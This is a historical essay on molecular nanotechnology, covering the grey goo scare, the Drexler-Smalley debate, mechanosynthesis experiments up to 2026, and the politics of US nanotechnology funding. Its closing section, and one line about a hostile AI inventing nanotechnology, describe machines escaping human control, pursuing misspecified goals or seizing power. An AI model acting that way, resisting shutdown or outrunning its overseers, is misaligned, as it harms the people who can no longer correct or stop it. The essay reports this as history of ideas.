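The arithmetic assumes that nothing runs short. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and wrote that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions. A ton of replicators would need at least a ton of the right ingredients. Machines in the middle of a growing mass would get no fresh supplies, so only the outer layers could keep copying themselves, and the mass would grow much more slowly than by doubling. If placing each atom released one electronvolt, a fraction of the energy of a typical chemical bond, a ton of replicators working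 at Drexler's rate would give off about eight megawatts of heat, enough to bring a ton of water to the boil in less than a minute. The machines would also make mistakes, and if they misplaced one atom in every million, each copy would contain a thousand errors.

These limits don't make a self-copying machine impossible. Bacteria face them too, and in good conditions they can copy themselves about as quickly as Drexler's machine, but they soon run out of food. Because of these limits, the doubling figure is a poor guide to how far replicators could spread outside the bottle.

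Drexler later replaced the free-floating replicator with a factory, which he described in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Small machines inside it would join molecules into blocks, larger machines would join the blocks into components, and so on up to a finished product. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his estimate that building a car from molecules would take only ten stages if each stage combined a thousand pieces. The factory would sit on a desk, unable to move around on its own. It could still make parts for more factories, so manufacturing capacity could grow exponentially, but people would have to supply each new factory with power and materials.

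### How Bill Joy made grey goo a public worry

The replicator was much more memorable than the factory. In April 2000 Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998. He worried most about things that can copy themselves, because a single release, malicious or accidental, could do harm far beyond its original scale.

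Joy's warning made news because of his background. He had written widely used software and helped design Sun's processors, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. The reporter Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet" and described the essay, about 20,000 words long, as a challenge to scientists to step back from dangerous advances. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified destructive self-replication as his main concern, but complained that others had seized on a passage Joy quoted from the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. Two years later Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of nanomachines. Baum cites both works as notable examples of how the public had become aware of nanotechnology's darker side.

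Some of Drexler's readers had been frightened of grey goo long before Joy wrote about it. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* gives a first-hand account of months of depression about grey goo after reading *Engines of Creation*. Relief came from other enthusiasts in Silicon Valley, who had found that grey goo was harder to design than they first imagined. Most of Joy's much larger audience had not followed those discussions.

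### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's ideas already had critics. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* records a dispute that began in 1996, when the magazine ran a six-page news story on nanotechnology. The institute, which Drexler had co-founded, called the story inaccurate and biased and published a rebuttal by Merkle. The story appeared four years before Joy's essay and before the United States had a national nanotechnology programme, so the scepticism did not begin as a defence of that programme's budget.

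In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in the same magazine in September 2001, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's nanorobots would arrive and replied, "The simple answer is never." *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), a second sceptical article in that issue, held that biology outmatched the futurists' fantasies. In *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, Finney (2001) copied long excerpts from Smalley's article to a mailing list and remarked that they contained little new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms.

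Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom would also have to control the atoms around it, because how strongly an atom bonds depends on the position and identity of all the atoms close by. In his account, each atom would need its own manipulator, but the manipulators are themselves made of atoms and would not all fit in the reaction region, which is only about a nanometre across. He called this the fat fingers problem. The sticky fingers problem was that the atom being moved would bond to its manipulator, which often could not release it in the right spot. He described both problems as fundamental and unavoidable.

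In April 2003 Drexler answered with an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website, which Baum's magazine, Chemical & Engineering News, printed that December along with three further letters. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without gripping every atom, because the atoms in a molecule hold each other in place. Ribosomes therefore show that precise building at this scale does not require a finger for each atom, which refutes the fat fingers argument as Smalley had stated it.

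Drexler was less fair when he accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never individual atoms, but the assembler in *Engines of Creation* builds "atom by atom (or group by group)" and makes replicas of itself. Smalley had taken the popular book literally and ignored the more technical work that followed.

The sticky fingers problem needed a different answer, because a machine that positions molecules must also release them. It can if the molecule's bond to the tool breaks more easily than its new bond to the product. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes a reaction that Merkle and a colleague had calculated. A tool inserts a carbon atom into a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, twists by 90 degrees to break one of its bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. The calculation gave chemists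 a specific reason to doubt that stickiness would always prevent assembly, but in 2003 nobody had carried out the reaction.

### Enzymes, water and systems engineering

In his first reply, Smalley apologised for any offence and praised *Engines of Creation* and the Foresight Institute. He understood Drexler to agree that the assembler's fingers could not place single atoms, and argued that they would also fail with larger building blocks, because those contain even more atoms to control. He accepted that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would select the right one, hold it and detect damage to it.

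Smalley then argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water would destroy. Living things build an enormous variety of structures, but no silicon crystals, steel or copper. If the machine did not use water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries, and Smalley asked Drexler to explain that chemistry.

Smalley was wrong to argue that water must limit every assembler. The Foresight Institute pointed out that Zaks and Klibanov had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and that some act on vapours with no liquid. But the fact that an enzyme works in a solvent does not mean that it can build a laser, and the Institute's correction did not include the example of the new chemistry that Smalley had asked for.

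Drexler's second letter rejected the choice Smalley had offered. His factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He predicted that with well-chosen ingredients the machines could perform about a million steps per second, as reliably as a computer switches digits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position, the ingredients or the surrounding atoms, or build something else.

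Drexler answered Smalley's questions about control, transport and breakdowns by appealing to systems engineering. Ordinary factories handle such problems with computers, conveyors, spare parts and allowances for error. He thought that researchers could begin with molecular machines that assembled themselves in liquid, use these to gain limited control over where reactions happened, and then build more capable machines. He believed uncoordinated science projects would not produce these machines, so he called for a coordinated programme, preceded by an independent scientific review.

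This was a reasonable reply to the questions about running a factory, but spare capacity does not help if the basic reactions do not work. Smalley's final letter focused on this problem. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually not be the desired one, "much like you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love". He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that worked reliably would be more than "a very, very short list". Drexler had calculations and analogies with known chemistry, but no experiments, and Smalley's objection was unresolved when the exchange ended.

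Smalley overreached when he told Drexler that failing to provide a working strategy was an implicit admission that the idea could not work. The evidence in 2003 supported saying that nobody knew how to build an assembler and that the chemistry might never be versatile enough, but not that assemblers were impossible.

### Why Smalley wanted to end the discussion

The most independent evidence of Smalley's motive is Baum's report that he thought talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler's open letter quotes Smalley as saying that people should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, should go forward. Drexler chose and shortened the quotation, but it connects the dismissal of grey goo with the future of the programme. The Foresight Institute went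 further and said that Smalley was protecting the source of his own research money, but this is weak evidence of his private reasons because the Institute was the other party to the quarrel.

Smalley also had a motive unrelated to grants. A few weeks before his last letter, he had spoken to about 700 school students near Houston. They had written essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best 30. Almost half assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most feared for a future in which such machines spread. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and asked other chemists to help him show children that self-replicating nanobots would not exist. The 30 essays were not a representative sample of students' views, but they explain why he was so angry.

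Smalley argued with Drexler in public and at length, which is more than many critics of speculative risks have done, but he expressed more certainty to the public than his arguments supported. This overstatement is where disowning the risk seems most likely, because someone who wants to calm frightened children or protect a research budget has a reason to call molecular assemblers impossible when the evidence shows only that nobody knows how to build them.

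### How a magazine made two camps

Chemical & Engineering News, the American Chemical Society magazine that published the exchange, also shaped it. Kaplan and Radin use the magazine as their example of "para-scientific media," a term they coined for publications that are closely tied to scientific journals but also address other audiences. They argue that its journalists recruited Drexler and Smalley to represent opposing sides of a much less tidy set of uncertainties, and that the resulting controversy drew readers and influenced policy and research agendas.

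The presentation of the exchange fits this account. The editors combined Drexler's open letter with the three replies under the label "Point-Counterpoint" and asked in the introduction whether assemblers were "physically possible". A yes or no answer would have done little to help a government judge which reactions might work, how often they would fail or how many decades the work would take. A chemist could have thought that some mechanosynthesis was feasible and that self-copying machines were a distant prospect at best, but neither letter-writer represented that view. On the day the exchange appeared, *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) compared it to the debates of the ancient Greeks, described a "current split in nanotech thought" and noted that personal pride and reputation were also involved.

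Smalley had already said "never", and Drexler had already challenged him by name, so their disagreement did not start with the magazine. But the magazine helped make these two positions look like the only ones available.

### Why Drexler gave up on grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that factories that do not copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing, and that manufacturers therefore had no reason to attempt the large amount of difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the runaway replicator scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he maintained that no physical law forbade it.

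He said that in 1986 he had feared people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore its dangers, so he sketched a worst case. He did not regret discussing the risks, but he wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo". He also wished he had started describing factories sooner, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm.

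Drexler had an interest in dropping the grey goo scenario, since he believed that efforts to separate nanotechnology from it had led scientists to deny that his original ideas were feasible. But he gave a reason that other people could check. It works well for accidents, because an industry that never builds free-living replicators cannot let one escape. It works less well for malice, because someone who wanted a weapon that spread by itself might accept the extra engineering that a manufacturer would avoid.

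Drexler was more worried about malice than about accidents. He wrote that the chief danger lay in what people would choose to do with powerful technologies in a world of economic and strategic competition. Weapons would not have to copy themselves to be dangerous if factories could make them cheaply and in huge numbers. Newspapers struggled to report this position clearly. The Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that powerful non-replicating weapons were a far more serious danger.

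### What experiments had shown by 2026

Physicists had been moving single atoms on surfaces since about 1990 with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that a tiny current flows across the gap. Reliable chemistry was harder because they rarely knew how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by using a broad, flat piece of silicon as the probe and putting the sharp tips on the surface opposite. These tips were tall molecules scattered across the surface, and each served both to image the silicon and to change it. The team works at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and includes Freitas and Merkle.

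The molecules have a rigid cage for a body, three legs that attach to the surface and a reactive group on top. The company described an earlier set in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). In the first test of the inverted microscope, the researchers lined up a molecule with one hydrogen atom on the silicon. They set the voltage to zero, so no current could drive the reaction, and brought the two sides together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The molecule pulled off the chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

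Adding atoms tests Smalley's objections more directly, because the tool has to release what it carries. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed a tool carrying two carbon atoms against bare silicon. The tool left the carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (about 54 per cent). In many other attempts it tore out a silicon atom instead. Smalley's prediction that pushing molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction was nearly right on bare silicon.

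The same company then got much better results by preparing the site. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. The tool delivered its carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X and placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

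In their longest test of reliability, they built two such chains side by side in four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all four without an error is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70.

Blue and colleagues also improved the tool by shortening its legs and replacing the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which strengthened the tool's grip. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials and never left carbon behind, though these results are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2 per cent. The team used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, and when a loose atom remained on the surface, they found and removed it too.

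Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems, at least in these limited systems. The organisation has a reason to be optimistic, since it is interested in cryonics and hopes that such tools will one day repair frozen bodies, but its conclusion is right. The tools work in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and release their cargo where the researchers want it. Drexler had said that changing the ingredients or the surrounding atoms would correct a wrong reaction, and both methods worked. Smalley was wrong to say "never" about the basic chemical step.

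His remark about a very short list has held up better. The published reactions remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms, all on silicon and at very low temperatures. Each tool works for only one reaction, and in the carbon experiments the researchers stopped to take an image after every small advance. Drexler's replicator would need about half a billion placements of carbon pairs, so a failure rate of one in a million would leave about 500 defects. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such automation may make the work faster, but speed alone would not enable a microscope to build another microscope.

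That gap matters to people with a newer fear, that a hostile AI would invent molecular nanotechnology to wipe out humanity. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, examines this fear. One premise of the fear is that machines can do chemistry by position, which the Ottawa experiments make more credible than it was in 2003. The experiments provide no evidence about whether anything could copy itself outside a laboratory.

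The experiments also had government funding, which advocates of molecular manufacturing had long sought in Washington. Cowie and colleagues credit the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company.

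## How US nanotechnology funding left out molecular manufacturing

While Drexler and Smalley were arguing about whether assemblers could exist, Congress was deciding whether to pay for a study of the question. The House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2003 that ordered one, but the law President George W. Bush signed that December ordered a study of a different subject.

The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 gave a legal basis to an existing research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Bill Clinton had launched in 2000 in his budget request for the 2001 fiscal year. The Act and the Initiative had different scopes, though some accounts merge the Initiative's launch with the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains that the Initiative coordinates the spending of many agencies,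 while the Act authorised money for only five of them. The Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health were not among the five, but they continued to fund nanotechnology under the Initiative.

Clinton initially requested $464 million. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for its five agencies from 2005 to 2008. Annual funding peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015. Funding totalled roughly $20.9 billion over 15 years.

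The science writer Ivan Amato supplied the title of the Initiative's launch brochure, "Shaping the world atom by atom". The phrase describes Drexler's proposal better than it describes most of what the agencies funded. The physicist Jones (2011) points out in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that scientists spelled out "IBM" in individual atoms in 1989, but most applications of nanotechnology control matter in quite different ways.

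### From molecular manufacturing to self-assembly

On 9 April 2003, the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, and Ray Kurzweil, both supporters of Drexler, were among the witnesses. The committee met to amend its nanotechnology bill on 1 May. According to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), it accepted two proposals by voice vote: Representative David Wu's for a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible, and Representative Brad Sherman's for a study of how to develop nanotechnology safely. The full House passed the bill six days later by 405 votes to 19. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) describes the debate before the vote as centred on possible effects on society.

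The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) sets out the brief for Wu's study. The National Academy of Sciences would examine the state of molecular manufacturing, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and try to reach a consensus on whether the technology was feasible. If it was, the Academy would also estimate when it might work on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

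The final law, as it appears in the U.S. Code, replaces all this with a single sentence calling for a one-time study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules drift about and stick together where their shapes and charges fit, as soap molecules do in a bubble. Drexler's machines would instead hold molecules and put them in place. Chemists had been using self-assembly for years, so researchers in the field already knew it was feasible.

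| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Questions | Barriers, current research, feasibility, timetable, research agenda | Feasibility |
| Safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the spread of molecular manufacturing, and four other subjects | The same list without molecular manufacturing |
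| Deadline for the safety study | Six years | The first three-yearly review, due by June 2005 |

The phrase "molecular manufacturing" disappeared from both studies, but Congress kept self-replicating machines in the safety study and asked for advice about them sooner than the House had. This complicates the usual story that somebody removed a frightening idea from the law, because anyone who simply wanted grey goo out would have cut the self-replicating machines. The change makes more sense as an attempt to deny Drexler's research programme an official hearing.

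The House and Senate negotiated the final text. The Senate passed it on 18 November and the House approved it by voice vote on 20 November, so members never voted separately on the new wording. Some may not have noticed it. The New Atlantis reported that during the House proceedings that day, Representative Michael Burgess, a co-sponsor of the original bill, looked forward to moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

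### Who asked for the change

Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who wrote an industry newsletter, at first thought the new wording was a mistake by politicians who had confused self-assembly with assemblers. Howard Lovy, an industry journalist, disagreed in Nanobot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003). He argued that somebody must have replaced the correct term on purpose, because the House version had used it. Harper and Holister soon agreed. They compared the new study to an investigation of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick, in a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted.

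Lovy found the best evidence of who was responsible. Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of a trade association called the NanoBusiness Alliance, told him that the Alliance's leaders had complained to Senator John McCain's staff in the autumn of 2003 about a section of the House bill. Lovy's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004) describes that section as a feasibility study of molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. McCain was in a position to act on the complaint, because the Congressional Record lists him as one of five senators behind an amendment to the Senate bill.

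Tinker had no obvious reason to invent this, particularly since the Alliance's own president, Mark Modzelewski, was ridiculing the idea. Modzelewski wrote that "denizens of their mom's basements" had dreamed up a "devious cabal" to explain the missing study. But he did not regret its disappearance. In remarks that appear in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". He also doubted that the new study would touch on molecular manufacturing, because he knew "the parties influencing the study".

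The Alliance asked for the change and got it, but no public document shows that McCain's staff made it because of the request. The Alliance clearly had some influence over the bill, though. *New science bill resolves key House, Senate disputes* (Government Executive, 2003) reported that the industry's main association was the chief proponent of a clearinghouse for commercial information, and the Act created one.

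Tinker's stated reasons were about money. The Alliance had told McCain's staff that the government should concentrate on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential" in the next 15 years or so, because they would give a better return. People were talking of spending $5 million on the study, and Tinker thought it would produce little more than a collection of Drexler's writings and some conference papers.

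The study's $5 million cost was about 0.14% of the money the Act authorised, so cost alone is a weak reason for dropping it. Tinker's doubt about the study's value was more reasonable, because a committee cannot find out whether a chemical reaction works by reading about it. But the House had also asked for a list of the barriers and a research agenda, which a committee can produce.

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor and Foresight Institute director, suspected another motive. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) excerpts a column in which he argued that businesses feared "spooky" discussions would frighten the public and hurt sales. If he was right, the deletion was a clear case of disowning. But Reynolds was on the losing side, and neither Tinker nor Modzelewski gave this as the reason. Their accounts still meet the definition in part, because the Alliance got a question excluded without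 answering it and wanted the money for its members' kind of work. However, the known request came from a trade association. Modzelewski spoke for "the legitimate scientific community", but there is no record of chemists lobbying McCain.

### What the 2006 review found

The National Research Council, which advises the government on behalf of the National Academies, carried out the study. Its *Statement of Task* repeats the wording of the Act, so the committee could have stopped after confirming that self-assembly works, but in its 2006 report it also assessed molecular manufacturing.

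The committee concluded that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices, but that errors became more likely as products became more complex. Nobody had shown experimentally that it could make complicated ones. For manufacturing beyond self-assembly, the committee looked to biological machinery working outside a living cell as a model. It found the reliability of such systems very hard to predict and knew of no experiments that supported the predictions. It therefore recommended experiments to test the theory, including small studies that would be useful in their own right.

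The committee's verdict was more moderate than Drexler's or Smalley's. The committee neither called molecular manufacturing impossible nor accepted that Drexler's calculations had shown it would work. It also partly answered Tinker by telling the government what kind of evidence was missing and how researchers might get it.

Drexler's allies helped shape the result. Christine wrote on the Foresight Institute's website, in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, that several of them had spoken at a workshop for the committee in early 2005. She guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and the Institute's board, had played a large part. His involvement is a reason not to treat the review as wholly independent, although the rest of the committee had to agree to the text.

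The recommendation had little effect. In January 2010, the year the Initiative's budget peaked, Adam Keiper reported in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the committee had asked for. That was slightly too strong. In a comment on the article, Jones replied that the Initiative had no doubt funded some research into doing chemistry with scanning tunnelling microscopes. According to the Foresight Institute, NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts had also paid for a study of self-replicating machines, in which engineers concluded that a useful one could be less complex than a Pentium 4 computer chip. But this was a design study, and Keiper was right that there was no programme of experiments.

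### Revolutionary benefits and familiar risks

The Initiative's supporters still had to justify spending so much on nanotechnology, and they often used language as ambitious as Drexler's. In 2000 the White House announced that nanotechnology would probably change how almost everything was designed and made, from vaccines to car tyres. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, shows that chemists openly rejected Drexler's ideas but made similar promises to an audience his vision had created. In a 1995 speech about storing energy in carbon nanotubes, Smalley compared the possible uses of nanotechnology to "the Christmas Wish List of our civilization".

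In 2006 Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, described the "dual repertoire" of calling nanotechnology revolutionary when promising benefits and familiar when answering fears. As van Lente and colleagues summarise it, the promises also rely on applying the word "nano" to a very wide range of research. A toxicologist who asks about a new sunscreen may hear that it contains only a finer version of an old powder, although the same powder counts as part of the coming industrial revolution in tallies of nanotechnology's benefits.

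Sparrow reached a similar conclusion from quotations he had collected, which described nanotechnology as both revolutionary and familiar. He found the revolutionary claims in the Initiative's own documents, one of which predicted that nanotechnology would change "almost every human-made object" within a century. The claims of familiarity appeared with "striking regularity" in discussions of the safety of nanoparticles, which are particles less than about 100 nanometres across. Writers would point out that everyone already breathes in nanoparticles from diesel exhaust, forest fires and sea air.

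Sparrow answered that some of those particles kill thousands of people a year in modern cities, so their familiarity doesn't make them safe. Sparrow also argued that manufactured nanoparticles have a uniform size and a particular structure, so they may behave differently from the accidental mixture in smoke.

It is seriously inconsistent to treat the small size of nanoparticles as a breakthrough in medicine but as nothing new in a safety assessment, because the promise and the danger often depend on the same property. Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnologist at Rice University, explained that such particles could deliver drugs because they can reach parts of the body that ordinary inorganic materials cannot. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds 2003) rightly quotes this as an advantage, but the same ability would worry a toxicologist.

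The same criticism does not apply to chemists who dismissed assemblers outright. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist whom Schummer quotes, answered the warning in 2001, though one can disagree with his answer. He wrote that the assembler was not a workable strategy and that there was nothing to fear from grey goo for the foreseeable future. He added that any robust self-replicating structures people did make would probably be chemical systems as complex as primitive bacteria, and would deserve careful assessment.

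Sparrow noticed a second contradiction, between descriptions of nanotechnology as inevitable and as precarious. When somebody proposed regulation, enthusiasts replied that the technology was coming anyway and resistance was pointless. When they wanted funding or changes in the law, they warned that the benefits might never arrive without help. He did not accuse individuals of hypocrisy, since most people in the debate made only one of the two claims in each contradiction. The contradictions appear when different people's statements are compared, so they are poor evidence of any one scientist's motives.

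### How nanoparticles became the official risk

In the early 2000s, critics of nanotechnology worried about both tiny machines and tiny particles. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, wrote about both, and by early 2003 it was calling for a moratorium. Prince Charles also expressed concern, and British newspapers ran many stories about grey goo. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

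Their report, published in July 2004, treated manufactured nanoparticles as the main safety problem. It recommended regulating them as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already sold in larger pieces, and that factories and laboratories avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more. The two academies discussed self-replicating machines in an annex and considered them too remote to need regulators' attention.

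American industry drew the same distinction more bluntly. In emails that Rawstern reproduces, Modzelewski told Reynolds that health and environmental questions about nanoparticles were "grave and serious", and that the industry therefore avoided mixing in the "comic relief" of Drexler's writings. The Alliance kept this position after he left. Its next leader, Murdock (2008), told Congress that companies had to identify and address any hazards as they developed new applications.

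Regulators with limited budgets had good reason to start with nanoparticles, which were more than a convenient substitute for the larger fear of molecular assemblers. Companies were already selling sunscreens that contained nanoparticles, workers were inhaling them, and toxicologists could test their effects in rats' lungs. Nobody could do a comparable experiment on an assembler, because none existed.

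Funding for safety research was slow to follow. The House Science Committee had rejected a proposal to reserve 5 per cent of the programme's funds, about $118 million over three years, for research on social and ethical implications. The Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency less than 1 per cent of the money it authorised, although other agencies could also pay for safety research. Five years later the National Research Council found that the Initiative still had no "overarching research strategy" for safety. The Tan Sheet's *Bill Takes Small Step Toward More Nanotech Research, Commercialization* (2008) reports this finding, along with the criticism that the Initiative had overlooked how few studies there were on managing the risks of consumer products.

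Regulators eventually wrote rules. Since 2013, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to label nanoscale ingredients "nano", and since 2020, chemical manufacturers there have had to provide specific information about the nanoscale forms of their substances. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency conditionally approved a product containing tiny particles of silver, and in 2017 it began requiring companies to report on the nanoscale chemicals they made. In a study introduced by Van Lente and colleagues, Frederick Klaessig describes how safety questions, once peripheral to nanotechnology, became central to what people meant by developing it responsibly. As this happened, he adds, other questions lost priority and became "undone science", meaning research that nobody carries out.

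These rules gave officials and customers new information and gave companies a reason to test their products. But requirements such as labels on face cream do not address the dangers that Drexler emphasised after he gave up on grey goo, which The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs* lists as weapons, economic disruption and political abuse. All three would come from what a molecular factory could make and who controlled it.

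The Act required the National Research Council to review the whole programme every three years, and to check each time whether it was paying enough attention to ethical, legal and environmental concerns. But it required the studies of feasibility and of self-replicating machines only once. After that, the reviewers had no specific duty to find out how close anyone had come to molecular manufacturing, though Congress could have given someone that job. Ideas for how to respond if someone got close already existed. Reynolds had proposed modest regulation modelled on the early rules for biotechnology, and had discussed export controls, professional ethics and inherently safe designs.

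Anyone monitoring molecular manufacturing would have had very little to report for the first 20 years. The most precise experiments in mechanosynthesis date from 2025 and 2026, and they are still a long way from a factory. The lack of monitoring has therefore done no visible harm. But a short update every three years would have cost almost nothing and given governments a better reason not to worry than the assurances of people who had never examined the question.

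### Were the visionaries robbed?

Drexler's supporters often describe this history as a theft. They say the physicist Richard Feynman described the idea in a 1959 lecture, Drexler named it and made it famous, and politicians funded it. According to this account, chemists and materials scientists then took the money and spent it on stain-resistant trousers. Keiper came close to this account in 2010, and Jones replied that it was "hugely misleading at almost every point".

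Jones argues that nanotechnology was never a single field that anyone could steal. Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer, coined the word in 1974 for machining surfaces to a precision of less than a nanometre, and electronics companies later used that kind of precision to make computer chips. Physicists were studying electrons in very small structures. Other researchers were trying to build circuits from single molecules, and their field had a long record of overpromising. Smalley and his colleagues discovered a new form of carbon in 1985, a year before *Engines of Creation* appeared. The British government started its own nanotechnology programme in 1988, 12 years before Clinton's. Each of these groups had its own leaders, methods and goals, and kept them after the funding began.

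According to Jones, the label "nanotechnology" was useful because it joined groups that had working products but little glamour with groups that had exciting promises but few results. This association made the products more interesting and the promises more believable. He also thinks politicians and business promoters did more than scientists to create the label, because they wanted a successor to biotechnology and the internet. Consistent with this, Schummer writes that most American chemists still knew nothing of nanotechnology in the 1990s, yet by 2003 chemistry was the country's dominant nanoscience.

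This is a good answer to the charge of theft. Most of the researchers who received the Initiative's money were continuing work that owed nothing to Drexler, and they had no obligation to build his machines. Jones admits that he was active in these disputes, and he had argued in his book *Soft Machines* that Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology. But he considers it a "serious mistake" that some popular histories have left Drexler out, and he thinks Drexler was more original than the story about Feynman suggests. He also reminds American readers that the dispute was largely theirs. By his estimate, only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was taking place in the United States, and researchers in China, Korea and Japan were getting on with their work without being drawn into the dispute.

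Jones's history does not excuse what happened to Wu's study. A committee could have spent $5 million finding out whether Drexler was right without reducing chemists' grants. Jones himself observes that the validity of Drexler's technical work had "largely been left unexamined", and the House had voted to examine it.

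## How AI researchers answered warnings about superhuman machines, 2005 to 2016

The leaders of nanotechnology could treat Drexler's warning as the work of an outsider. That was harder in AI because, when the field was young, two eminent mathematicians had warned that thinking machines might escape human control.

### Early warnings and broken promises

Norbert Wiener of MIT had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine that acted faster than people could follow could be dangerous even if it was no smarter than they were. By the time they understood what it was doing, it might be too late to switch it off, so they would have to be sure beforehand that they had given it the purpose they really wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt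 its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. As evidence that machines could outperform their makers, Wiener cited a checkers program that learned from experience and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training.

That programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation in the same journal, Science, four months later. He wrote that a machine was not a genie, had no will, and, apart from malfunctions, produced only what people had put into it. This was a serious reply to Wiener's claim that machines could be original. But it did not address the bottle factory, which could ruin its owner by following his instructions exactly, even without a will.

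Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

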